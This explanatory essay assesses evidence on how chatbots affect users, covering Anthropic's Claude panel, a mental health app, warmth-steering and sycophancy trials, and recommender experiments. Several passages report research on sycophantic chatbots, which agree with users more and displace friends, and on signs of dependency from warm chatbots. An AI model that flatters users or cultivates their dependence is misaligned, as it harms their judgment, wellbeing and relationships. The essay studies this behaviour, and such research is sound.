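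The near-zero correlation between amount of use and how users fared is useful evidence against the fear that every extra hour with Claude makes users slightly worse off. It cannot refute the idea that heavy use weakens people, although 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) treats that idea as refuted. Averages may hide differences between people, as Anthropic notes. The records also cover only Claude, so a light user of Claude may have spent hours a day on ChatGPT.

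Between March and September, the 624 people's average score for felt capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. None of the other three measures changed significantly. Agreement fell most, by 0.12 points, with a statement about building new skills and knowledge. Anthropic interprets this as people feeling that they were progressing more slowly.

Felt capability fell by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24, three times the overall fall. 凤凰网 reports that scores also fell among those aged 25 to 34, held roughly steady from 35 to 54, and rose slightly from 55. In interviews, a quarter of the youngest group described at least one skill that had deteriorated, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. The youngest group also scored lowest for deliberate use of AI, at 3.54 out of 5, against 4.50 among people aged 65 and over.

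The study can't establish that AI is eroding young people's confidence, because it had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and being new at something can make anyone feel less capable. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall in confidence. Surveying people of the same age who did not use AI, in the same months, would have shown how much of the fall was seasonal.

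How capable people feel is also a poor measure of their skill. According to 虎嗅网, people who said a skill had deteriorated did not rate themselves as significantly less capable overall. They may have counted what they could do with Claude as part of their own ability. If so, people could lose a good deal of skill before their ratings fell.

The quality of the questions is another weakness. Anthropic wrote its own, and Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher, telling Al Jazeera that validated ones would have been fairly easy to use. 凤凰网 reports that the scales had an internal consistency between 0.60 and 0.69, where 1 would mean that the questions in a scale measured exactly the same thing and researchers often look for at least 0.7. Consistency this low weakens correlations, but not enough to hide a strong link with amount of use. With a consistency of 0.65, a true correlation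 of 0.30 would appear as 0.24.

### What the missing Claude users could change

Only 28% of the people in Anthropic's first wave answered the second. This did not create the fall in felt capability, because both averages come from the same 624 people. It does make it hard to say what happened to the group as a whole. The average change for all 2,192 people depends mostly on the 1,568 who did not return:

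change for everyone = 0.285 × (−0.09) + 0.715 × change among those missing

| Change among the 1,568 who did not return | Change for all 2,192 |
|---|---|
| −0.27 | −0.22 |
| −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0 | −0.03 |
| +0.04 | 0 |

If the missing people's average score rose by 0.04, as it would if four in every hundred of them moved up by one point, there would be no overall fall. If they instead declined as much as the youngest group did, the true fall would be more than twice the reported one. Both are plausible, since people who were thriving might have been too busy to answer the second survey, and people who felt less capable might have cancelled their subscriptions and ignored it.

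Researchers can correct for differences that they have measured. Suppose that people aged 18 to 24 made up 20% of the first wave but only 10% of those who returned, and that their scores fell by 0.27. To produce an overall fall of 0.09, everyone else's scores must have fallen by 0.07. Giving the young people their original weight changes the result to:

0.2 × (−0.27) + 0.8 × (−0.07) = −0.11

This correction assumes that the young people who returned resembled those who did not. To test that, a company could randomly pick 100 of the people who dropped out and try hard to reach them, with phone calls or a larger payment. It would learn more about the effect of attrition from their answers than from another 1,000 answers from willing volunteers.

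This problem does not affect the March correlations, which use the whole first wave, but satisfied customers may have been more willing to take part in the first place. 凤凰网 describes the participants as active, paying users, so anyone who had already given up on Claude was left out. Anthropic plans to follow young people beyond its own customers, which would help.

### Why new users of an app often improve

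Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has published much more favourable results. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,284 new users when they started and again four weeks later. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company.

| Measure | At the start | After four weeks | d |
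|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality (0 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days on which they left home (0 to 7) | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |

The researchers also asked users how much they agreed that they had special abilities that others lacked, because a flattering chatbot might inflate people's opinion of themselves. The average barely changed, from 2.19 to 2.18 on a four-point scale.

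These improvements are similar in size to effects that researchers take seriously in trials, but the study had no control group, and new users would probably improve anyway. People tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad. Such periods usually pass, so their next scores will be better on average even if the help does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

The study contains enough information to estimate how large this effect might be. Users' first scores for life satisfaction accounted for 28.1% of the variation in their later ones, which implies a correlation of 0.53. Suppose that people like those who sign up for Ash average 6.0 in an ordinary week, and that they signed up when they were at 4.96. With no benefit from the app, their expected score four weeks later would be:

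6.0 + 0.53 × (4.96 − 6.0) = 5.45

The actual average was 5.46. The 6.0 is invented, and if the true figure were 5.2, regression to the mean would explain only about a fifth of the improvement. Without a control group, nobody can tell which of these two figures is closer to the truth.

A second problem is that Van Swearingen and colleagues included only people who had completed both questionnaires. These people used Ash on an average of almost 18 of the 28 days, and the median user spent about 39 hours in sessions, or more than 80 minutes a day. Someone who tried the app twice, felt worse and deleted it would not appear in the results. Measuring only those who stayed to the end is called survivorship bias, and it can make a product look better than it is.

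People who used Ash on more days reported better outcomes, after the researchers accounted for users' first scores. Ten extra days of use were associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction. The app may help people who use it more, but people whose lives are improving may also find it easier to keep up a routine, and people who are getting worse may stop. The number of messages people sent did not predict any of the four outcomes in the table.

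Heavier use was associated with better outcomes for Ash, slightly worse outcomes for Character.AI, and no difference in outcomes for the Claude app. The products may differ in their effects, since Ash is designed for mental health support and most people use Claude for other things. But the studies recruited different people, followed up after different lengths of time and treated dropouts differently, so comparing their results cannot establish which product is better for its users.

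### The long dispute over social media and teenagers

Researchers have studied social media this way for much longer and with larger samples, and they still disagree about the results. Much of the argument began with cross-sectional surveys, which question people only once. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed data on 355,358 adolescents in the US and the UK and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. For comparison, they noted that regularly eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with wellbeing.

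Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that the analysis combined social media with activities such as watching television, and girls with boys, which could dilute a serious effect on girls who used social media heavily. They also argued that the percentage of variation explained is a misleading measure of practical importance.

Their second objection has some merit. If technology use explains 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, the correlation between the two is about 0.06. Teenagers whose use is two standard deviations above average would then score about 0.25 standard deviations lower on wellbeing than teenagers whose use is two below. If 10% of the light users scored low enough to suggest depression, about 15% of the heavy users would. A parent might reasonably care about that difference if technology caused it, but a cross-sectional survey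 cannot show whether it did.

Panels addressed the question of cause more directly. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) used yearly data on 12,672 British adolescents to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. The researchers described the effects as "small at best". The effects ran in both directions between social media use and life satisfaction, were clearer among girls, and depended on the method of analysis. *Does time spent using social media impact mental health?* (Coyne, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) followed 500 young people for eight years. When they spent more time on social media than usual, they were not more depressed or anxious a year later.

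*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) used longitudinal data on 17,409 people aged 10 to 21. Heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and around 19 for both. Averaging across all ages would have made these links look weaker, which is a reason to take the age pattern among Claude users seriously even though its cause is unknown.

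To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations at the usual significance threshold, researchers need a panel of roughly 3,100 people. With 439 people, as in the Character.AI study, they could reliably detect only links of about 0.13 standard deviations or more. If a study of that size finds no significant link, it therefore does not rule out effects like those debated for social media.

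For video games, better records of use did not reveal larger effects. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), which Anthropic cites, combined surveys of 38,935 players with publishers' records of their play. It found that playing time had little or no effect on well-being. Players' motivations did matter, much as deliberate use did among Claude users.

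Jonathan Haidt makes a different objection to all of this research in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that social media changed the social lives of entire groups of teenagers, even those who rarely used it, because their friends were online and no longer available in person. A panel that compares heavy and light users cannot detect harm that affects both equally. The same could happen with chatbots. A teenager who never uses one may still have fewer people to talk to if her friends have started taking their problems to ChatGPT.

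## Trials that assign people to different chatbots

In a panel survey, people choose their own chatbots and decide how much to use them, so heavy and light users may differ from the start. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the chatbots at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which tested how a warm, friendly chatbot affects people over a month. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, recruited 2,028 UK adults and assigned them to versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in warmth. The colder versions were formal and distant, while the warmer ones joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

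Participants talked to their version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed their emotional lives or UK politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout rates were similar across groups.

### Changing a chatbot's warmth

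The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to give it written instructions, but users can override them by asking it to behave differently. If participants assigned a cold chatbot could make it friendly just by asking, the groups would no longer receive different treatments.

Kirk and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies to train another such list, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's numbers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. The researchers created the trial's five versions by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. When simulated users asked the chatbots to change their manner, models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points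 on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points.

However, the vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Participants with warm chatbots therefore probably also got more agreement, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

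### A model for repeated measurements

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Researchers usually analyse repeated ratings like these with a model of this form:

outcome = baseline + condition + time + condition × time + person effect

A simplified version for the warm and cold chatbots is:

rating = baseline + 11 × warm + 0.19 × time − 0.36 × warm × time + person effect

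Here "warm" is 1 for people with a warm chatbot and 0 for people with a cold one, and "time" is the number of sessions since the first. Each term has its own meaning:

- The baseline is the average rating of the cold chatbots in the first session.
- The condition term, 11, is the lead that the warm chatbots had in that session.
- The time term, 0.19, is how much ratings of the cold chatbots rose per session.
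- The condition × time term, −0.36, is how much the warm chatbots' lead changed per session. Their own ratings therefore changed by 0.19 − 0.36 = −0.17 points.
- The person effect allows for the fact that some people give higher ratings than others to everything.

By the twentieth session, 19 sessions after the first, the lead had shrunk to about 4 points:

11 − 0.36 × 19 = 4.2

Slightly more than half of this change came from people coming to like the cold chatbots more, and the rest came from people liking the warm ones less. A one-day test of both kinds would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. If the trends had continued, the cold chatbots would have overtaken the warm ones at about session 32, but the trial ended before then. Warm and cold chatbots scored about the same for helpfulness on average, and the difference between them did not change significantly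 over the month.

Without the person effect, researchers would overstate the certainty of their results. The trial produced 37,556 ratings of engagingness from only 1,996 people. If lasting differences between people accounted for half the variation in ratings, those ratings would provide only as much information for comparing the groups as about 3,800 independent ratings. The full model also allows each person's ratings to rise or fall at a different rate.

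People's feelings about a chatbot often change over time whichever version they use, so it is important to separate those changes from differences between versions in how feelings change (condition × time). In *Tailored to you*, 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and others used one with no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use.

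The gap between groups can also widen over time. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app that participants had to use at least twice a week. The app's users and the control group started with similar levels of positive emotion. The users' levels were higher by 0.23 standard deviations in week four and 0.33 in week six, so a one-week trial might have missed the benefit.

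### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but some gamblers, for example, feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this among chatbot users. They measured liking with ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by asking participants each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

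People with warm chatbots reported about 6 points more sadness at their conversations ending, on a 100-point scale, than people with cold ones. This sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the groups, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. Over the same period, people came to feel less understood by their chatbots, and this feeling also declined faster with warmer ones.

But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. Their sadness that the conversations were over could then partly reflect knowing that there would be no more of them. Some participants may also have been sorry to lose a pleasant routine that paid £12 an hour.

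As a behavioural test that did not rely on ratings, the researchers let participants choose at the end whether to say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye in that study. This supports the idea that attachment grows with use, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. On average, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

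After a month, participants with warm chatbots rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than those with cold ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start. They also scored about 5 points higher on belief that AI systems are conscious. Neither effect was significant a month after a single session.

To see how often liking and wanting separated in individuals, the researchers estimated whether each person's scores rose or fell:

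| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. But this combination was less common than expected by chance. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28% would have shown both (0.41 × 0.68). The classification also treated tiny and large changes the same, though the researchers ran further checks on the size of the changes.

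Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more fell into the dependency group, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was one in 11, or about 9 points, between warm chatbots that discussed emotional subjects and cold ones that discussed politics. Part of this difference arises because ratings of warm chatbots fell, and anyone whose liking falls already meets half the definition of dependency. These figures are a reason to study dependency directly, but they don't show that one user in 11 becomes dependent.

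### The most appealing amount of warmth

Five levels of warmth allowed the researchers to draw a dose-response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as the dose increases. They fitted a curve that could bend:

effect of warmth = b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

Here λ is the strength of the steering vector. If b₂ and b₃ were zero, each equal increase in λ would have the same effect. Instead, engagingness, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate strength of 0.5. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because a chatbot seems false when it displays strong emotions or claims a life of its own. A trial that compared only the neutral and warmest versions could have missed much of the effect.

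Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the warmth of replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Warmth rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28. If these ratings are reasonably accurate, an ordinary chatbot was already approaching the level at which people become most attached, and making it slightly warmer would increase attachment. The comparison is approximate because two models with the same warmth score can express warmth differently.

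Memory had much less effect than warmth. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this did not make it more likeable or engaging and had no detectable effect on their wellbeing. Memory did shift their ratings of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points for warmth.

### Wellbeing after a month

Before and after the four weeks, participants answered standard questions about loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warm and cold groups did not differ significantly on either score. For emotional health, the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This interval is narrow enough to make even a modest average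 effect of warmth unlikely, so the result is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small trial.

Warm and cold chatbots might help or harm people equally, so finding no difference between them does not show that a month of chatbot use has no effect. To compare a month of use with almost none, Kirk and colleagues had to rely on the separate study in which people used the chatbot once. Participants who had discussed their emotions for a month had about the same emotional health as people in that study. Those who had discussed politics were slightly better off, by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have taken up time people could have used better, without harming them directly. They did not randomise people between the studies, so other differences might explain the result.

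The main trial randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotions or politics with a chatbot. Those who discussed their emotions ended up 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health, although they relied on the chatbot more. The gap is very small, and nobody knows whether it would grow, but it is at odds with the common assumption that discussing one's feelings with a chatbot every day is bound to help.

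### Why heavier use is not a randomised result

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants, which accompanied OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT logs. The researchers assigned each person to one chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants and chatbots exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

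The assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use, even though the conversations differed. With about 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison of two modes had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Comparing two of the nine groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for people's starting scores improves these figures somewhat, but the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in other chatbot studies. Everyone also had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one for a month changed people's loneliness.

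Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Imagine that 30 people in every 100 have a bad month for reasons unrelated to AI. They score 6 on the three-item loneliness scale and talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day. The other 70 score 4 and talk for five minutes. The heavy users are two points lonelier, although the chatbot has affected nobody. Every assigned group has the same mix of people and the same average:

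0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6

Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not solve the problem, because the bad month began after loneliness was first measured. Fang and colleagues also found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and were more drawn to it. Trusting the chatbot and being drawn to it might also lead people to use it more.

A trial can test the effect of heavier use by randomly assigning, for example, some people to five minutes a day and others to half an hour. A less intrusive method is to send reminders to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two halves. If reminders increased average use by ten minutes a day and loneliness by 0.1 points, researchers could attribute the increase in loneliness to the extra ten minutes, as long as the reminders did not affect loneliness in any other way. Zhao and colleagues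 instead paid people in their trial to stop using AI assistants altogether.

### Sycophancy, friends and advice

The three-week sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues complements the work on warmth, because its chatbots differed in how much they agreed with people but not in tone. Participants talked to their chatbot every other day, and another group had no chatbot. The lower satisfaction with social contact described earlier comes from comparing the sycophantic group with the neutral one. On its own, this comparison shows that the choice of chatbot matters, but not whether people with a sycophantic chatbot were worse off than they would have been without one.

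Three shorter experiments help explain why agreement from a chatbot might affect friendships. In the first, 228 people rated what they would want when discussing a personal situation. They valued care and understanding much more from someone close to them than from an AI system (d = 0.77), but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second, another 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. They felt that the sycophantic one gave more care (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but no more useful information. The sycophantic chatbot was therefore competing with friends and relatives to provide what people most want from them.

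In the last of these experiments, 592 people talked to a chatbot and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, relative or partner. After a sycophantic conversation, they expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). If people acted on that feeling, they might have fewer serious conversations with friends without spending less time with them.

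Ibrahim and colleagues tested another explanation, that a sycophantic chatbot might lower the user's opinion of the other person in a quarrel by taking the user's side. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not lead them to blame the other person more or make them less able to see that person's point of view. This result counts against the explanation, but it does not rule out resentment that builds up over many conversations.

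The three-week trial found no sign that the sycophantic chatbot brought the wider benefits that support from other people often brings. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group did not feel significantly better understood by other people or become more willing to accept that they might be wrong. They also did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person.

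They did report stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, and people often follow through on such intentions. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But it also cites evidence that people are less likely to adopt moral advice when an AI system justifies it badly.

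High rates of following a chatbot's advice are poor evidence that the advice is good for people. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may be happier or poorer a month later, and might have left anyway. To measure how advice affects wellbeing, researchers need to compare people who received it with a randomly chosen group who talked about something else. The trial by Kirk and colleagues in effect made this comparison. People who discussed their emotions scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, than those who discussed politics, but their emotional health was slightly worse.

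### Relief today and no change next month

The most favourable evidence on companion chatbots comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale immediately before and after.

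| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a conversation with a stranger, and people felt less lonely after talking to it than they had expected. Its advantage was 11.7 points over doing nothing but only 3.7 over YouTube. People in the "nothing" group had to sit without devices, people or pets, which made them lonelier, so that comparison probably overstates how much a chatbot would help on an ordinary evening. The groups were also small, because about half of the 601 people recruited failed comprehension checks and were excluded. The results held when the analysis included most of these people.

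In a longer experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. They report that the chatbot consistently reduced loneliness over that time. However, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of a control group that didn't use a chatbot and filled in much shorter daily surveys. People who felt no better may have been more likely to leave, although the researchers ran further checks that included the dropouts. Their other experiments suggest that chatbots help mainly by making people feel heard.

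A three-week trial found no such benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. Both groups did so on an average of 6.6 days a week. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which might lead them to seek company or might only mean that they missed it.

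These results can all be right. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the relief that companion chatbots give as temporary, and some arithmetic shows why a long trial might not detect it. The effect size in the 15-minute experiment implies that loneliness scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each conversation reduced loneliness by 6.8 points for two of a person's 16 waking hours, the average reduction over the day would be:

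6.8 × 2 / 16 = 0.85 points

0.85 / 27 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

Researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The two-hour duration is an assumption, since these studies didn't measure how long the relief lasted. Monthly questionnaires may also miss brief relief because they ask how people feel in general.

The same relief after each conversation is compatible with very different long-term effects. Here are three imaginary users who all feel 7 points less lonely after every conversation:

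| User | Day 1, before and after | Day 28, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Relief accumulates | 40 → 33 | 30 → 23 |
| Relief wears off by the next day | 40 → 33 | 40 → 33 |
| User grows lonelier between conversations | 40 → 33 | 48 → 41 |

To tell these users apart, researchers have to compare the scores before each conversation with a control group's scores on the same days. Kirk and colleagues found that the relief from each conversation can also shrink. Averaged over the month, conversations with warm chatbots left people about 2.5 points more positive than conversations with cold ones, but the improvement in mood with warm chatbots declined by 0.12 points a session.

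Someone who feels less alone for two hours on a bad night has still gained something, even if the following week is no different. It is less clear that a company should advertise this temporary relief as a treatment for loneliness, because people usually take "treatment" to mean a lasting improvement.

### What short, paid trials can show

The trials differ considerably in how much people used the chatbots and what the researchers compared them with.

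| Trial | Length and amount of use | Compared with | Social or emotional result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One week, 15 minutes a day | No chatbot | Less loneliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks, every other day | Other styles of chatbot, or none | Sycophantic group less satisfied with social contact than neutral group |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Three weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
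| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks, about 11 messages a day | Other modes and topics | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Colder versions | No significant difference |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Six weeks, at least twice a week | Control group | More positive emotion |

Paid, scheduled conversations are unlike ordinary use. Participants in the warmth trial spoke to their chatbot for less than three and a half hours in total, while the median user in the study of Ash, the mental health chatbot, spent about 39 hours in sessions over the same number of days. People in trials also talk when a session is due and usually choose from a list of topics, whereas in ordinary use they may turn to a chatbot at two in the morning after an argument. But payment and reminders help keep people in a study, and losing half of them could bias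 the results more than an artificial schedule does. One compromise is to assign people to different chatbots and let them use their chatbot as much as they like. The assigned groups remain comparable even if some people use their chatbot far more than others.

General samples also include many people who would never seek company from a chatbot. In the warmth trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and only 4% did so daily. If warm chatbots lowered the emotional health of those 4% by one standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average would fall by 0.04 standard deviations. That is within the trial's confidence interval, so the reassuring average doesn't rule out serious harm to a small group. Trials that recruit lonely people or heavy users would detect such harm more easily, but they would need close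 monitoring and clear rules for stopping early.

None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks, and extending their trends can produce absurd results. In the warmth trial, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, which would add up to about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale. The trend must slow at some point, but the trial doesn't show when. Researchers could contact the same participants a year later at modest cost. This could show whether a month with a warm chatbot had lasting effects, though not what a year with one would do.

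Most of the effects are small. The difference in social satisfaction between the sycophantic and neutral groups (d = 0.20) means that a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Nobody could notice an effect this small in a single user, but it could still matter to a company choosing between two versions of a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people, especially if the better version costs no more to run.

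Testing many outcomes creates another problem. If researchers test 20 independent outcomes and a chatbot affects none of them, they still have a 64% chance of at least one result below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Kirk and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that researchers call significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. Take five invented results:

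| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 |

Researchers find the lowest row whose p-value is within its threshold, and count that result and all above it as significant. Here only two results pass, although four were below 0.05. Kirk and colleagues also registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues also registered social satisfaction beforehand, but as an exploratory measure. Their finding passed a correction for multiple tests, but it still needs to be tested in a new trial with satisfaction as the main outcome.

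Finally, nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, and participants may guess what the researchers hope to find. Asking people how lonely they are just before and after a conversation makes the purpose fairly obvious. De Freitas and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with a single measurement afterwards and still found a benefit. Measuring behaviour, as in the goodbye test, would also help. Researchers could ask participants to share records of their calls and messages, to check whether people who say they are in touch with friends as often as before really are.

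## Experiments on recommender feeds: company tests and academic trials

Companies that run recommender systems carry out far more randomised experiments than academics do. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Their paper grew out of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most industry tests last two weeks or less, although companies judge their own success over quarters or years. The specialists have therefore developed several ways of estimating long-term effects, some of which researchers could use to study chatbots.

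### Why a two-week test can mislead

A two-week A/B test of a new version of a product (B) against the current one (A) may give an accurate result for those two weeks that does not hold over the following year.

Some effects shrink as the novelty wears off. When Pinterest, a site for collecting images, tested badges, the number of people using it each day rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow as people learn how a product has changed. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining gap closes by the same fraction each day, only 28% of the final effect will have appeared by the end of a two-week test.

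People who leave can also distort a test's results. Suppose 1,000 people each use an app for 30 minutes a day, and a change drives 50 of them away while the other 950 increase their use to 31 minutes. Average use among active users rises by 3%, but total use falls by 2%. Counting the people who left as zero minutes fixes this only if they leave before the test ends. Short tests also include too few light users. A one-week test includes everyone who opens the app daily, but only about 23% of those who open it once a month.

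The specialists largely agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. Microsoft researchers once looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the other direction, and could not find one. But the known exceptions often involve the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |
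| Facebook switched off ranking rules against clickbait and other poor content for some users | The number of items shown to them rose by about 0.4% after a month | They were less active after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant | They spent less time on Facebook | They spent more time on it after a year |

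Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Companies publish the surprising ones more readily, which makes them look frequent, but they also stop most tests too early to detect any. More fundamentally, these comparisons cover only early and later engagement, so even perfect agreement between the two would not show whether users were sleeping worse or learning less.

### Holdout groups

The most direct remedy is a longer test. A company can keep a small, randomly chosen holdout group on an old version for months while everyone else receives each change. The difference between the two groups is the combined effect of all the changes.

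Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report a test of this kind at Netflix, where all of them worked. For 60 days in early 2025, the company kept some subscribers on the recommender it used in February, while others received every improvement its engineers released. The experiment covered more than 8.5 million people.

People with the updated recommender watched 0.37% more, about 13 extra seconds per hour, and played 1.2% more distinct titles. Their viewing shifted from the biggest hits (defined as the most popular 5% of titles) towards moderately popular ones. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. According to the researchers, a recommender defaults to hits when it has too little data on who would enjoy something else. Better algorithms need less data to identify who would enjoy a moderately popular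 film, but an obscure one still generates too little. The gains in viewing were stable or growing throughout the 60 days, so novelty is unlikely to explain them.

It is harder to say whether subscribers were better off. They gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, but they played 0.62% more titles, so the share of their plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were titles that people cared about less and would otherwise have skipped. The experiment measured viewing and ratings but included no survey of whether people were happy with how they had spent their time. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, extra viewing could come from better content or from content that is merely harder to stop watching.

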